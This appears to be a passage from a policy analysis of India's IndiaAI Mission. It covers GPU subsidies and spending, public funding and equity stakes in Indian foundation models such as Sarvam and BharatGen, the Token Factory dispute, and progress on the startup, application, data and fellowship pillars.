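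Both accounts can be true. Juspay and the robotics firm CynLr were ordering hardware to use as they liked, while the Mission offers rented time to approved projects, perhaps on a short lease. A firm whose product runs continuously on GPUs may not be able to rely on that. If so, offering more processors on the same terms will not help such firms much.

### Subsidy allotted and subsidy paid

The Takshashila Institution wrote in its February 2026 budget note that the compute pillar had "disbursed" over Rs 1,100 crore in subsidies, with more than 85% going to Indian generative AI models. The Mission cannot have paid out that much. It had spent Rs 276.10 crore on all seven pillars by the end of December 2025. Even if it had spent its entire revised estimate by February, all of it on GPUs, the total since its launch would have been Rs 819 crore.

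The Takshashila Institution's figure probably counts subsidies approved, while the Rs 276.10 crore counts money paid, so the two would not conflict. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, the portal's public list of allotments, gives a "Total Subsidy Allocated" of Rs 1,325.87 crore, and a slightly earlier version of that total would fit the Institution's figure well. However, the Institution did not say where its number came from, and the government has not published how much of the Rs 276.10 crore went to GPU providers.

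Even without the model builders, some of the figures don't match. If the builders received 85% of Rs 1,100 crore, about Rs 165 crore remains for other users. But a 40% subsidy on 93.18 lakh hours of H100 time would be only about Rs 57 crore. Some projects may get far more than 40%, or the subsidy may cover other services such as storage. Kate told Singh that the subsidy typically covers 40–60% of costs, which would close part of the gap.

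The Rs 1,325.87 crore is 29% of the compute pillar's five-year outlay and more than the whole Mission's budget for 2026–27. Some of it will never be paid out, because approvals lapse and projects use less than they asked for.

### Foreign customers and a five-year purchase

On 12 October 2026 Business Standard reported that the government was likely to encourage the Mission's providers to sell computing to customers anywhere in the world. The providers had asked for this, and an official said foreign sales would keep them profitable until Indian demand picked up. They would charge foreign customers commercial rates, above L1.

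The Mission pays only for the GPU hours its own users consume, so unused capacity costs it nothing directly. The companies bid far below market prices to join the list, presumably because they expected plenty of work, but many of their machines were then underused.

If Indian demand recovered, a provider would have a reason to prefer a foreign customer paying the market price to a subsidised student at the L1 rate. The report does not mention any rule that would put Indian users first. The government has presented the 38,000 GPUs as a shared national facility, but if providers may sell the time abroad, that total will be a less reliable measure of what Indian users can get.

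The second change in the same report could affect public spending much more than the first. An official said that in the new round for 10,000 GPUs, the government will buy five years' worth of GPU time from the successful bidders, then give it to startups, researchers and others as they apply. The state would then carry the risk of machines going unused, which providers have carried until now.

The report gives no total cost, but a rough estimate is possible. Ten thousand GPUs running continuously for five years supply 438 million GPU-hours. At the average L1 rate of about Rs 115 an hour, they would cost about Rs 5,040 crore, more than the compute pillar's entire outlay. That is about Rs 1,000 crore a year, the whole of the Mission's present budget. The total would be about Rs 2,500 crore at the Gaudi 2 rate of Rs 57 an hour, and about Rs 7,360 crore at the rate of Rs 168 for AMD's MI300X.

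The government may negotiate a lower rate for a booking this long, or buy only part of each machine's time. The commitment would also outlast the Mission, so the planned second phase would probably have to fund part of it. In any case, the purchase would end the arrangement that has kept spending on GPUs low. The government would pay whether or not anyone used the machines, so higher spending would no longer indicate higher use.

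### Compute or data

Sahdev objects to this pillar of the Mission because computing gets cheaper without public help, while India's languages will not be recorded without deliberate effort. Sahdev would keep the GPU subsidy but argues that the next rupee would do more good spent on data, because good data is becoming harder to get. Machine-written text is filling the web and crowding out rare words and regional usage. The last fluent speakers of some languages are old, and data protection rules are making it slower and more expensive to collect what remains. In ten years the government will be able to buy better GPUs for less, but it may no longer be able to record some of the speech.

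Sahdev would spend the money on digitising court records, university theses and All India Radio tapes, and on fieldwork in languages with no written record, with speakers giving consent and being paid. Subbarao makes a similar argument from the users' perspective, saying that "50,000 H100s will not save you" if Indian-language training text is scarce.

The reply is that Indian teams need computing now. A low price in 2030 does not help a researcher whose grant ends in 2027, and a language corpus is no use until someone can afford to train a model on it. The market in 2026 has also not behaved as Sahdev's argument would suggest. Gokul N A, CynLr's founder, told Business Standard that prices of industrial-grade chips sometimes swing by a factor of two or three. The Mission's H100 rate fell only from Rs 153 in May 2025 to about Rs 140 after the third round. Sahdev describes a trend over many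 years in the cost of a given level of AI ability, and that trend is compatible with a shortage lasting a year or two.

But the shortage is a weaker argument for the subsidy than it seems. Rahul Agarwalla, an investor, told Business Standard that startups' problem in their first year is access to computing rather than its cost, because cloud companies give them free credits. A 40% discount does not reduce the wait for GPUs. Private supply is also growing quickly. Yotta, one of the Mission's providers, plans to order 95,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). That is about two and a half times the Mission's whole pool.

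The case for subsidised computing is therefore strongest for people whom the market serves badly. Among these, Kate named academic institutions, government projects that must keep their data in India, and developers working in Indian languages. University researchers are the clearest example, since they have no investors and get fewer free credits than startups. They also need much less computing than the model builders, who have received most of the subsidy.

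The Mission has spent so little on compute and data that it has not yet had to choose between them. The compute pillar has a large unspent outlay, and the government could move a few hundred crore rupees of it to data without reducing anyone's access to GPUs. That would more than double the Rs 199.55 crore set aside for the Datasets Platform, which includes the AIKosh data portal.

The five-year purchase would change this. If the Mission pays in advance for 10,000 GPUs until about 2031, it will commit public money to today's hardware at close to today's price, and much of the unspent outlay will be unavailable for anything else. Sahdev's objection is stronger against that purchase than against the scheme so far.

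## Public funding of Indian foundation models

Most of the Mission's GPU subsidy goes to a small group of teams building foundation models in India. The government calls these models "sovereign", meaning Indian organisations build and control them. Some teams also receive grants, and at least one has given the government a claim on its shares.

### How the government chose the builders

IndiaAI opened its call for proposals on 30 January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released a strong open model built at fairly low cost, which revived debate about whether India should build its own. Vaishnaw expected a "world-class" Indian model within nine to ten months, according to Indian Startup News' *Indian govt receives 67 proposals for domestic AI foundational models*.

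Applicants could propose a large language model, a multimodal model (which handles images or sound as well as text) or a small model for a single field. A panel of experts from IndiaAI judged the proposals on the team, the technical approach, the timetable, the likely uses and whether the project could cover its costs, according to IndiaAI's *Information webinar on call for proposals for India's foundation AI models*. The panel reviewed proposals every month in order of arrival, and IndiaAI could close the call once it had selected enough, so even a strong team could miss out by applying late.

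IndiaAI had received 506 proposals in three phases by the final deadline of 30 April 2025, according to its *Building India's foundational AI models*. The government chose its first winner, the Bengaluru startup Sarvam AI, on 26 April, according to a release from the National e-Governance Division (NeGD, 2025). Soket AI, Gnani.ai and Gan AI followed in May, and Vaishnaw urged the new teams to aim for the global top five in their fields.

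Eight more builders joined in September 2025, including Tech Mahindra, ZenteiQ and BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay. By then Vaishnaw had changed his mind about what India needed. According to Business Standard, he said that models built for one sector's problems would be more useful and more in demand, and that the government would prefer small models for fields such as health, farming and law, while still supporting some large ones.

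By July 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones. In November Business Standard reported that 12 startups were developing the 20 models, the same number of startups as were selected in the first two rounds. The government has therefore probably not added a team since September 2025, and there are more models than teams because some teams are building several.

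The Innovation Centre's target is 15–20 models with more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is a rough measure of its size. The 20 proposals also match the top of that range, but the eight small models are meant to be far smaller than the target size.

### Grants, credits and equity

The call for proposals set out two stages of funding. IndiaAI would first fund model development through a grant, credits for GPU time or both, released in instalments as a team reached agreed milestones. Later it could invest more in return for shares, but only "on mutual consent and agreement", according to domain-b's *India gets into AI mode, plans to build own LLM*. Teams could combine this funding with money from investors, state governments or other ministries. The funding terms that Janmabhumi reproduced from the call include no percentages.

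The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) say that the first four startups would receive credits and funding for up to 25% of their compute costs, with 40% of this support as a grant and 60% as equity.

Reports differ on how much of the compute bill the government covers. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* cites unnamed sources for the 100% figure. According to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a news report reposted on a forum, the compute portal's data show that the government subsidised Rs 98.68 crore of Sarvam's Rs 246.71 crore GPU bill, or 40%.

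The table applies each version to Sarvam's bill, in crore. The last row shows the result if the state covers the full cost and the 40:60 split applies to all of it.

| Version | State support | Grant | Equity | Sarvam pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guidelines as written | 61.68 | 24.67 | 37.01 | 185.03 |
| The 40% subsidy on the portal | 98.68 | 98.68 | – | 148.03 |
| Full cost, split 40:60 | 246.71 | 98.68 | 148.03 | 0 |

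The grant in the last row is the same as the subsidy on the portal, so the 40% and 100% figures may describe the same deal, with the portal listing only the grant.

The 25% in the Guidelines may be a limit on funding for expenses other than compute. *From Proposals to Products*, by the policy institute IMPRI, describes support that covers compute, plus an additional sum for other expenses such as datasets and staff. If that sum can be up to a quarter of the compute bill, the drafting committee may have mistakenly combined two separate terms. This is a guess, but the Rs 98.68 crore on the portal is consistent with the other two versions and not with the Guidelines as written.

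The government awarded BharatGen much more. Its Rs 988 crore grant is the largest in the programme, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build*. The grant equals half the Innovation Centre's five-year outlay and about two-thirds of the Rs 1,500 crore that, according to Outlook Business' *Govt to Extend IndiaAI Incentives to 8 Homegrown Foundational-Model Teams*, was set aside as incentives for model builders. It is also more than three times what the whole Mission had spent by the end of 2025, so most of it must still have been unpaid then.

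Some of BharatGen's award is probably for things other than GPUs. The award and Sarvam's subsidy add up to Rs 1,087 crore, but by 8 October 2026 the portal listed only Rs 1,058 crore in subsidies across all 16 approvals for model builders. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, cites an analysis by ThePrint for the portal figures.

### The government's stake in Sarvam

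Sarvam issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures in return for the computing it received. These are a form of company debt that must convert into shares at an agreed point, so the holder ends up owning part of the company instead of being repaid.

The government expected to hold about 1–2% of Sarvam after the conversion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*, which cited The Economic Times. The debentures were due to convert during a $300 million funding round that valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion. An official told The Economic Times that the state had to get something of value in return for the Mission's support, even though it had not invested cash.

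The size of the stake helps to check the funding terms. At about Rs 90 to the dollar, Sarvam was worth Rs 13,500 crore, so a 1–2% stake would be worth Rs 135 crore to Rs 270 crore. The equity part under the Guidelines, Rs 37 crore, would buy less than 0.3%. The Rs 148 crore in the last row of the table would buy 1.1%. If Sarvam issued debentures for the Rs 98.68 crore subsidy, they would convert into 0.7%, or about 1% if the government converted at a discount of about 25%. The stake therefore fits either of the other two versions but not the one in the Guidelines.

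On 25 June 2026, the Free Press Journal reported that the conversion was still to come. Sarvam had by then closed the first part of the round, raising $234 million from investors led by the Indian IT company HCLTech. By late October, it had raised $345 million that year, 87% of all funding for startups building AI for Indian languages, according to *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026). The round has therefore probably closed, but that does not confirm that the government has received its shares.

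A holding of 1–2% would give the government a share of any profit but very little say in how Sarvam is run. A right to use the models it funds could matter more. Abhishek Singh, then a senior MeitY official, said that builders could sell their models but the government would keep "full autonomy" to use them for public good, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. If the contracts include that right, a ministry could put a funded model into a public service without negotiating for it.

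### What the builders have produced

The table compares what some of the builders planned in 2025 with what officials and news reports had described by the end of November 2026. The planned sizes for Soket, Gan and Gnani come from a May 2025 Press Information Bureau release.

| Builder | Planned size (parameters) | Models so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | 120 billion | 30 billion and 105 billion |
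| Soket AI | 120 billion | EKA-1 |
| Gan AI | 70 billion | Still in development |
| Gnani.ai | 14 billion | A speech-to-speech model; others in development |
| BharatGen | 2 billion to 1 trillion | Several, in text, speech and vision |
| ZenteiQ | – | Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B |
| Chariot | – | Chariot-1, for text and speech |

Sarvam has come closest to its original plan. Its larger model has slightly fewer parameters than promised and just over the Mission's target of 100 billion. The company had agreed to make its model open source, and Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) groups Sarvam's models with other "open-weight" ones, meaning anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own machines.

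BharatGen has the widest range of languages. In February 2026 the science minister, Jitendra Singh, told the upper house that its text model would cover all 22 constitutionally recognised languages by the end of that month, according to Daily Excelsior's *Dr Jitendra updates RS about Bharat GenAI*. He said its speech and vision models already covered 15. Singh called BharatGen India's first government-owned sovereign language model, which distinguishes it from Sarvam's. BharatGen also plans to make its models open source. It had already released Param-1, a 2.9-billion-parameter model, before the Mission selected it, so not all of its models can be credited to the Mission.

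Gnani.ai's model takes speech and replies in speech, which could help people who do not read easily. Vaishnaw named it among the notable models in July 2026. Four months later, Business Standard listed Gnani among the companies still working to release models, so the speech model may be an early version or only part of what Gnani agreed to build.

MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, launched Chariot-1, the newest of these models, on 26 November 2026, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). It consists of a language model and a text-to-speech model that speaks English and 10 Indian languages. Its developer, Chariot, trained both from scratch in India. MeitY described Chariot as one of the first four teams the Mission selected, but the government named those four in 2025 as Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan. Either one of them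 has changed its name or the ministry made a mistake.

Chariot-1 processes Indian scripts with a method called IndicShift. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are short pieces of words, and the cost of running it depends on how many tokens it handles. Many models split Indian scripts into far more tokens than English. Because many Indian scripts have letters for the same sounds, IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters, so that what the model learns from Hindi can help it with Bengali or Tamil.

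According to the statement, Indian text needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens with IndicShift than with OpenAI's GPT tokeniser, or as few as 400 instead of 1,000. The statement also reported that models trained with the same computing power did 5–8% better on Indian languages and no worse on English and code. Chariot reported that training three sizes of its model together was 62% faster than training them separately.

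These results measure efficiency, not how well Chariot-1 answers questions. The launch statement, as IANS reported it, gave neither Chariot-1's size nor scores comparing it with other models. Vaishnaw's reply to Parliament in July gave sizes for Sarvam's models but no test results.

In November 2026, an official said that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, the most capable in the world. This is the nearest thing to an official comparison, but the official did not mention a test, and the figure means little without one. Getting 80% of the best score may be good enough on a school-style exam, but it is much worse on long tasks where errors add up. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step job without an error about 60% of the time, while one that is 80% as reliable at each step will almost never do so.

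The gap in size is also wide. Sarvam plans to release a model with a trillion parameters by about the end of February 2027, nearly ten times as large as its biggest so far. Even that would be smaller than the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States and Moonshot and Alibaba in China, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix in *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026). The American companies do not publish the size of their models, so the comparison with them is an estimate.

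### Why build Indian models at all

Supporters of sovereign models usually argue first that foreign companies have less reason to serve India's smaller languages well. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the venture capital firm Lightspeed, told reporters that India cannot simply adopt foreign products and has to build and run AI locally, at prices its users can afford.

The argument about price is weaker than the one about language. Phoenix also reported that OpenAI charges less than $5 a month in India, so at least one foreign company is already selling at Indian prices. Some of the technical advantages may not last either, because IndicShift is open source and a foreign developer could use it too.

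Dependence on foreign suppliers is a more serious concern. In a foreword to the Guidelines, Krishnan wrote that a few global players control most of the computing, data and models. A foreign supplier can raise its prices, withdraw a model or change how it behaves, and its government may order it to cut off customers abroad. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, warned in November 2026 that reliance on foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Raghavan has an obvious commercial interest, but the risk is real. It is greatest for defence and essential public services, and much smaller for a shop's chatbot, because the shop can switch suppliers.

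The main argument against public funding is that India is spending too little to catch up and may be paying for models that few people will choose to use. The GPU subsidies committed to all the Indian builders total about $118 million. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share offering in November 2026, nearly 700 times as much. The sums are not strictly comparable, because Indian builders also have private money and do not all aim to match the best general-purpose models. But a sovereign model that is far behind the leading ones protects India from dependence only if people are willing to use it.

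Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan think comparisons with Anthropic miss the point. They accept that supporting foundation models is a legitimate national priority, but object to picking a few champions. They think the government should create conditions in which many companies can experiment and fail with models, chips, data, security products and the software that runs models for customers. They also argue that the Mission relies too heavily on committees to hand out scarce computing power.

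Support is concentrated among model builders, which held 83% of the committed GPU subsidy, according to figures from ThePrint. Researchers, students and fellows together had Rs 10.14 crore, or 0.8%, and some researchers received only Rs 18.

Some of that concentration is justified, because training a large model takes thousands of GPUs working together for months. If the Mission had divided Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs equally among the 506 proposals, each would have received eight, and nobody could have built a 105-billion-parameter model. But this does not justify giving researchers so little, since the Mission could double their subsidy for about 1% of what it has committed to the model builders.

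### Sarvam and the Chinese models

A dispute in November 2026 tested these arguments. Sarvam launched Token Factory, which lets businesses choose from several AI models and pay by the token, without running their own hardware. The models run on GPUs in India and include Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma 4 31B and five Chinese models: two versions each of DeepSeek and GLM, and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

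The launch came in the same week as Raghavan's "digital colony" warning. Critics asked why a company that had received public money to build Indian models was now selling access to Chinese ones. The reaction was strong enough to make the headline of a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026).

According to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), the government denied that Sarvam had misused the Mission's support. It said the support was for developing Indian models and had nothing to do with Sarvam's commercial services. Sarvam said the service runs on GPUs it bought with private investment.

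If that is right, Sarvam did not break the terms of its funding. The published terms tie payments to progress on the model and do not restrict what else a builder may sell. The separation between public and private money is not entirely clear, though, because subsidised GPUs for training leave a company with more of its own money for other things, including a service like this one. The effect is probably small for Sarvam, which raised $345 million in 2026, about 30 times the Rs 98.68 crore subsidy.

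That ratio also raises the question of whether Sarvam still needs public help. The subsidy may have mattered a great deal in 2025, when the company had less money and the Mission's backing may have reassured investors. By late 2026, Sarvam was a weak candidate for more subsidy because it could raise this much privately.

Token Factory makes India less dependent on foreign technology in some ways but not in others. When Sarvam runs DeepSeek's open-weight model in India, customers do not have to send their data to China, and DeepSeek cannot switch off the copy that Sarvam has downloaded. For a business worried about losing access, this provides most of the benefit of a sovereign model. But Sarvam cannot make DeepSeek release its next model openly, nor can it check everything that went into training the current one, which could contain political bias or hidden faults.

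Running models in India does not by itself keep customers' data safe. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that criminals now sell prompts and answers taken from companies that run AI models, at around $1,000 a terabyte. Some of this material contains passwords or details of banks' internal systems. They note that India has no mature security standard for such companies and few domestic firms that check them, a gap that more funding for model builders would not fill.

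The dispute casts more doubt on the claim that India's models are close to the frontier. Sarvam has an incentive to promote its own model, yet it expects customers to pay for others. Companies that offer this kind of service usually carry many models, and a customer may want a cheap one for one task and a powerful one for another, so this does not mean Sarvam's model is bad. But it suggests that a funded Indian model cannot yet replace the best open-weight models from abroad for every commercial use. The case for public funding is therefore stronger where foreign models are weak, as in smaller Indian languages and speech, or where the government cannot risk using them.

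### Domestic models in critical sectors

The government is considering a rule for cases of the second kind. On 9 November 2026, a week before the Token Factory dispute, officials told Business Standard that the government was likely to push for the use of Indian models and AI agents in critical sectors that the state owns or runs, such as defence and aerospace. It could ask critical central and state government departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models altogether. It has also asked defence bodies, which are developing their own models for networks cut off from the internet, to review how they could use models built under the Mission.

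Unnamed officials described this plan and gave no date for an order. If it goes ahead, it could help the builders more than another round of GPU subsidies, because it would give them customers. It would also give the government a direct interest in whether the models work, which targets for the number of models do not.

The risk is that departments would have to use weaker tools where mistakes do the most harm. A defence agency might accept a less capable model for translating or summarising documents in return for full control over it. But it could be worse off using such a model to find security flaws in its own software if its attackers used better ones. A rule that allowed exceptions based on published tests of each model on the relevant task would reduce that risk. The "80 per cent" figure is too vague to serve as such a test.

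The proposed rule would also define sovereignty differently from Token Factory. As the official described it, sovereignty would depend on who developed the model, not where it runs, so a critical department could use Sarvam's own model but not the copy of DeepSeek that Sarvam runs on Indian GPUs. Officials have not said how they would treat an Indian company's model built on a foreign open-weight one. Developers would need to know that before deciding whether to pay for training from scratch.

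## Money for startups, applications, data and training

Startup Financing is the Mission's third-largest pillar, with Rs 1,942.50 crore to finance 1,050 AI and deep-tech startups. It has the fewest visible results so far. The Mission has picked 20 startups for an accelerator in Paris, but there seems to be no public figure for how many startups it has financed or how much it has paid them. Officials have reported more progress on applications, data and training, though some of what they count as progress is only approvals.

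| Pillar | Five-year target | Target for 2025–26 | Latest reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup Financing | 1,050 startups | 100 startups, 5 industry-led projects | 20 startups chosen for an accelerator |
| Application Development | 25 projects | 5 projects | 62 prototypes, 20 solutions deployed |
| Datasets Platform | Curation units in 50 ministries and departments | Units in 30 | More than 9,500 datasets, 273 models |
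| FutureSkills: fellowships | 13,500 students | 1,000 students | 686 students |
| FutureSkills: labs | 570 labs | 120 labs | 27 opened, 543 more approved |

### Startup financing

The outlay averages about Rs 1.85 crore per startup. GENESIS, another MeitY scheme, has Rs 490 crore for about 1,600 startups in smaller cities, or roughly Rs 31 lakh each. The Mission's average is six times as high, which suggests MeitY expected to put large sums into some growing firms as well as small sums into new ones.

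In December 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told Parliament that it had held several rounds of consultation on a three-stage scheme for funding startups. Pre-seed money helps a team turn an idea into a first product, seed money helps it find customers, and growth money helps it expand. Seven weeks later, the ministry's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025) repeated the statement about consultations almost word for word.

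The form the money would take is less clear. On the same day in February 2025, a member of the upper house asked whether the ministry had set up a fund of funds for AI infrastructure, which would invest in venture capital funds instead of directly in companies. MeitY's answer, *Fund of Funds to Support Development of AI Infrastructure* (2025), did not name one. The ministry promised startups "streamlined access to funding" from product development to commercialisation, but did not specify whether this would be through grants, loans or shares.

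The startup scheme was late. Soon after the Cabinet approved the Mission, the head of MeitY's startup agency said the scheme should start in the financial year beginning in April 2024, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Mission gets Rs 2,000 Crore Fr Start-Ups*. With less than two months of that year left, MeitY was still describing consultations.

The accelerator is the pillar's most visible activity. IndiaAI runs it with Station F, a large startup campus in Paris, and the business school HEC Paris. It planned for the first ten startups to spend four months there, learning how to enter the European market. In April 2026 it chose ten more, in fields such as health, climate and satellite data, according to Rediff's *How IndiaAI Mission Is Helping AI Startups Scale Globally* (2026). Inc42's *National Startup Day 2026* describes the stays as fully funded. But the accelerator provides mentoring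 and contacts rather than the risk capital the Cabinet promised, and 20 startups would be less than 2% of the target even if MeitY counted them as financed.

By December 2025, the Mission had spent Rs 276.10 crore in total, equal to only 14% of the outlay for its startup pillar. Startups must have received much less than that, because the same money also paid for GPUs, models and students. The Takshashila Institution judged in February 2026 that most of the spending had gone to computing and that the other pillars were getting little attention.

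The government publishes this kind of figure for other schemes. Its Electronics Development Fund has helped channel Rs 1,335.77 crore into 128 startups and companies, according to IANS's *Govt-backed EDF mobilises Rs 1,335.77 crore for 128 startups, companies* (2026). MeitY told Parliament in February 2025 that SAMRIDH, its accelerator programme, had selected 175 of about 300 planned startups.

The delay matters more because private money for new AI companies has shrunk. Indian AI startups raised a record $1.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, but the ten largest deals took 90% of it, according to Prokerala's *India AI funding nearly doubles to record $1.6 billion in Jan-Sep* (2026), which reports data from the research firm Tracxn. Seed funding fell by 42% to $69.2 million, and the number of companies raising money for the first time fell from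 60 to 24. At about Rs 90 to the dollar, the Startup Financing outlay is worth $216 million, about three times the seed total, so a working scheme could have made a real difference.

The same data make the target look too high. Financing 1,050 startups in five years means 210 a year, while private investors completed only 87 deals with Indian AI companies in those nine months and 149 in the same months of 2025. The Mission would have to back many firms that investors have turned down. Some may be good companies that investors neglect, for example because they sell to government hospitals that pay slowly, but others will be weak. MeitY could require a private investor to invest alongside the state, which would screen out some weak firms but also exclude the neglected ones that most need public money.

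### Other public money for AI companies

AI companies can also look for public capital outside the Mission. The Research, Development and Innovation scheme has an outlay of Rs 1 lakh crore over six years, nearly ten times the Mission's. Its budget for 2026–27 is Rs 20,000 crore, 20 times the Mission's.

According to the Takshashila Institution, the scheme works in two steps. A special fund within the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, a government research funder, makes long-term loans to several fund managers on easy terms. These managers then lend to private companies at low or zero interest, or they can buy shares instead if the company is a startup. The scheme will also help set up a fund of funds for deep technology.

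AI is one of the fields the scheme funds, particularly for Indian problems in farming, health and education, but it competes for money with energy, quantum computing, space, biotechnology and others. The scheme also starts at a later stage than the Mission's pillar. A technology must have reached at least level 4 on a standard nine-level readiness scale, which roughly means that it works in a laboratory. A team with only an idea, the kind that pre-seed funding is for, would not qualify. Companies must also repay loans, so loans suit firms that expect income fairly soon.

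If AI companies received a tenth of this scheme's 2026–27 budget, they would get Rs 2,000 crore in one year, slightly more than the Mission's Startup Financing pillar has for five years. But a large budget does not guarantee spending here either, as the cut in 2025–26 showed.

The Cabinet has also approved a Rs 10,000 crore fund of funds for startups, including deep technology startups, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Startup India Fund of Funds 2.0 to Mobilize Venture Capital*. Separately, VCCircle's *SIDBI backs Cedar Hill Capital's AI-first fintech fund* (2026) reports that SIDBI, a state development bank, has committed money to a private fund for financial technology companies built around AI.

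These larger schemes may have made a separate AI fund seem less urgent to MeitY. But they are a poor substitute if the government wants its money to influence how companies build AI. Fund managers choose the companies and negotiate the terms, and they have little reason to ask for safety tests or shared data unless the government requires it. MeitY could write such conditions into a scheme of its own.

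### Applications for public services

The Application Development Initiative has Rs 689.05 crore for 25 projects, or about Rs 28 crore each. By August 2026 the government had held 11 hackathons and innovation challenges, which led to 62 prototypes and 20 solutions deployed in public institutions, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*.

If each deployed solution counts as a project, the pillar is four-fifths of the way to its target, but this may overstate its progress. MeitY also set a target of four hackathons for its foundation model work in 2025–26, so some of the 11 may belong to a different pillar. ANI's report of the minister's reply gives only the totals, with no names, costs or results, so a "deployed" solution could be a national service or a trial in one office.

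IndiaAI opened its first Innovation Challenge on 13 August 2024 with 13 problems in farming, health care, governance, learning disabilities, and climate and disasters. Startups, students, charities, researchers and companies could enter, and IndiaAI had about 900 applications by the end of September. The proposals included farming advice in Indian languages and a system for finding disease earlier in X-rays. Committees of ministry representatives and outside experts then chose 30 applications for further development, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026).

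IndiaAI launched a second, narrower competition, the CyberGuard hackathon, in October 2024. Its partner was the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, which works with a national website where people report online crime. Victims describe what happened in their own words and may choose the wrong category, so entrants had to build language software that could analyse and classify the reports more accurately. IndiaAI received 263 responses.

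The value of such a tool depends on whether complaints reach the right investigators sooner. A count of deployments doesn't measure this, so the centre would need to record how many reports went to the wrong place and how long each report took, both before and after it started using the software. It would also need to know what the software cost to run.

MeitY is unlikely to run out of ideas for AI projects. By July 2026 the Mission had identified 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries, about 30 for each project in the target, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). At a workshop in April, ministries assessed their data and worked on plans for using AI. It will probably be harder to find departments that can test a tool, buy it and keep it running after the competition ends.

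The government could most easily apply its own AI governance principles when it funds applications. It writes the problem statements and public bodies use the resulting tools, so it can require tests for errors and bias, and a way for people to appeal decisions, before a tool affects anyone's benefits or medical care.

### What is on AIKosh

AIKosh, the Mission's platform for data and models, has grown quickly. When IndiaAI launched it on 6 March 2025, it had about 300 datasets from around ten organisations, and 80 models. It had over 890 datasets by mid-2025, according to Bose, and more than 5,500 by January 2026, according to Inc42.

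Official figures for the number of datasets in February 2026 differ. A government backgrounder on the *India AI Governance Guidelines* gives more than 9,500, while another document from the Press Information Bureau gives 7,541. Both give 273 models. Officials may have counted the datasets on different dates or defined a dataset differently.

Under that definition, a short table of rainfall figures could count the same as a thousand hours of recorded speech. MeitY planned from the start to bring in non-personal and anonymised data from existing government platforms, and to add data from private contributors. Much of the growth may therefore be older data that AIKosh has made easier to find. This saves researchers from searching many government websites, but it does not supply the new recordings and digitised archives that Sahdev wants.

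The pillar's formal target, for data curation units in ministries, concerns the quality of data more than the quantity. If these units clean and label their ministries' data properly, they could help developers more than several thousand extra files would. A better measure of AIKosh's progress would be the amount of usable speech and text it holds in each language, the number of downloads, and the models developers have trained on its data.

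Companies seem to want more than AIKosh offers. In July 2026, industry representatives suggested to Vaishnaw that Indian universities set up data trusts, according to Prokerala's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026). A data trust holds data on behalf of others and controls who may use it and for what. Vaishnaw said the government could start with a pilot at IIT Hyderabad, in partnership with industry.

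A hospital or bank that would never put its records on an open platform might share them through a trust. The trust could also refuse access to developers who broke the rules, which would give the government a practical way to regulate how the data is used. That makes it a more direct tool of governance than most of what the Mission funds, but in July it was only a proposal.

### Fellowships

By July 2026 FutureSkills had awarded 686 fellowships at 178 institutions, or 5% of its target of 13,500, according to ANI. MeitY had told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that it planned 1,000 fellowships for 2025–26 alone, so it must have missed at least one of that year's fellowship targets.

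The Mission has awarded fellowships faster recently. The total was just over 200 in July 2025, so the Mission awarded about 480 in the following year. To reach 13,500 by March 2029, when its five years end, it would have to award around 4,800 a year, ten times as many as in that year. The pillar's three extra years of funding would help if MeitY is allowed to spend the money on new students as well as those already enrolled.

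MeitY made the task harder by raising the target, apparently during 2025, without changing the pillar's outlay. It had earlier told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that it would support 5,000 students and set up 200 labs. The new target includes four times as many undergraduates and twice as many master's students, but still 500 doctoral and postdoctoral students.

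The undergraduate fellowship is worth Rs 1 lakh, according to a university press release in the New York Statesman's *7 Chandigarh University Students Win Prestigious IndiaAI Fellowship*. At that rate, funding all 8,000 undergraduates would cost only Rs 80 crore, about 9% of the pillar's outlay. The fellowship may not do much to change what students do, though, because it is for students already working on an AI project. One winner at Chandigarh University was building a virtual teaching assistant that responds to students' emotions, and might well have built it without the award. A doctoral fellowship is more likely to affect what someone does, since few people can spend several years on research without an income.

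The fellowships are also unevenly spread across states. Students from Tamil Nadu received 162 of the 686, or 24%, though about 5% of Indians live there. The state has many engineering colleges, which probably explains part of this.

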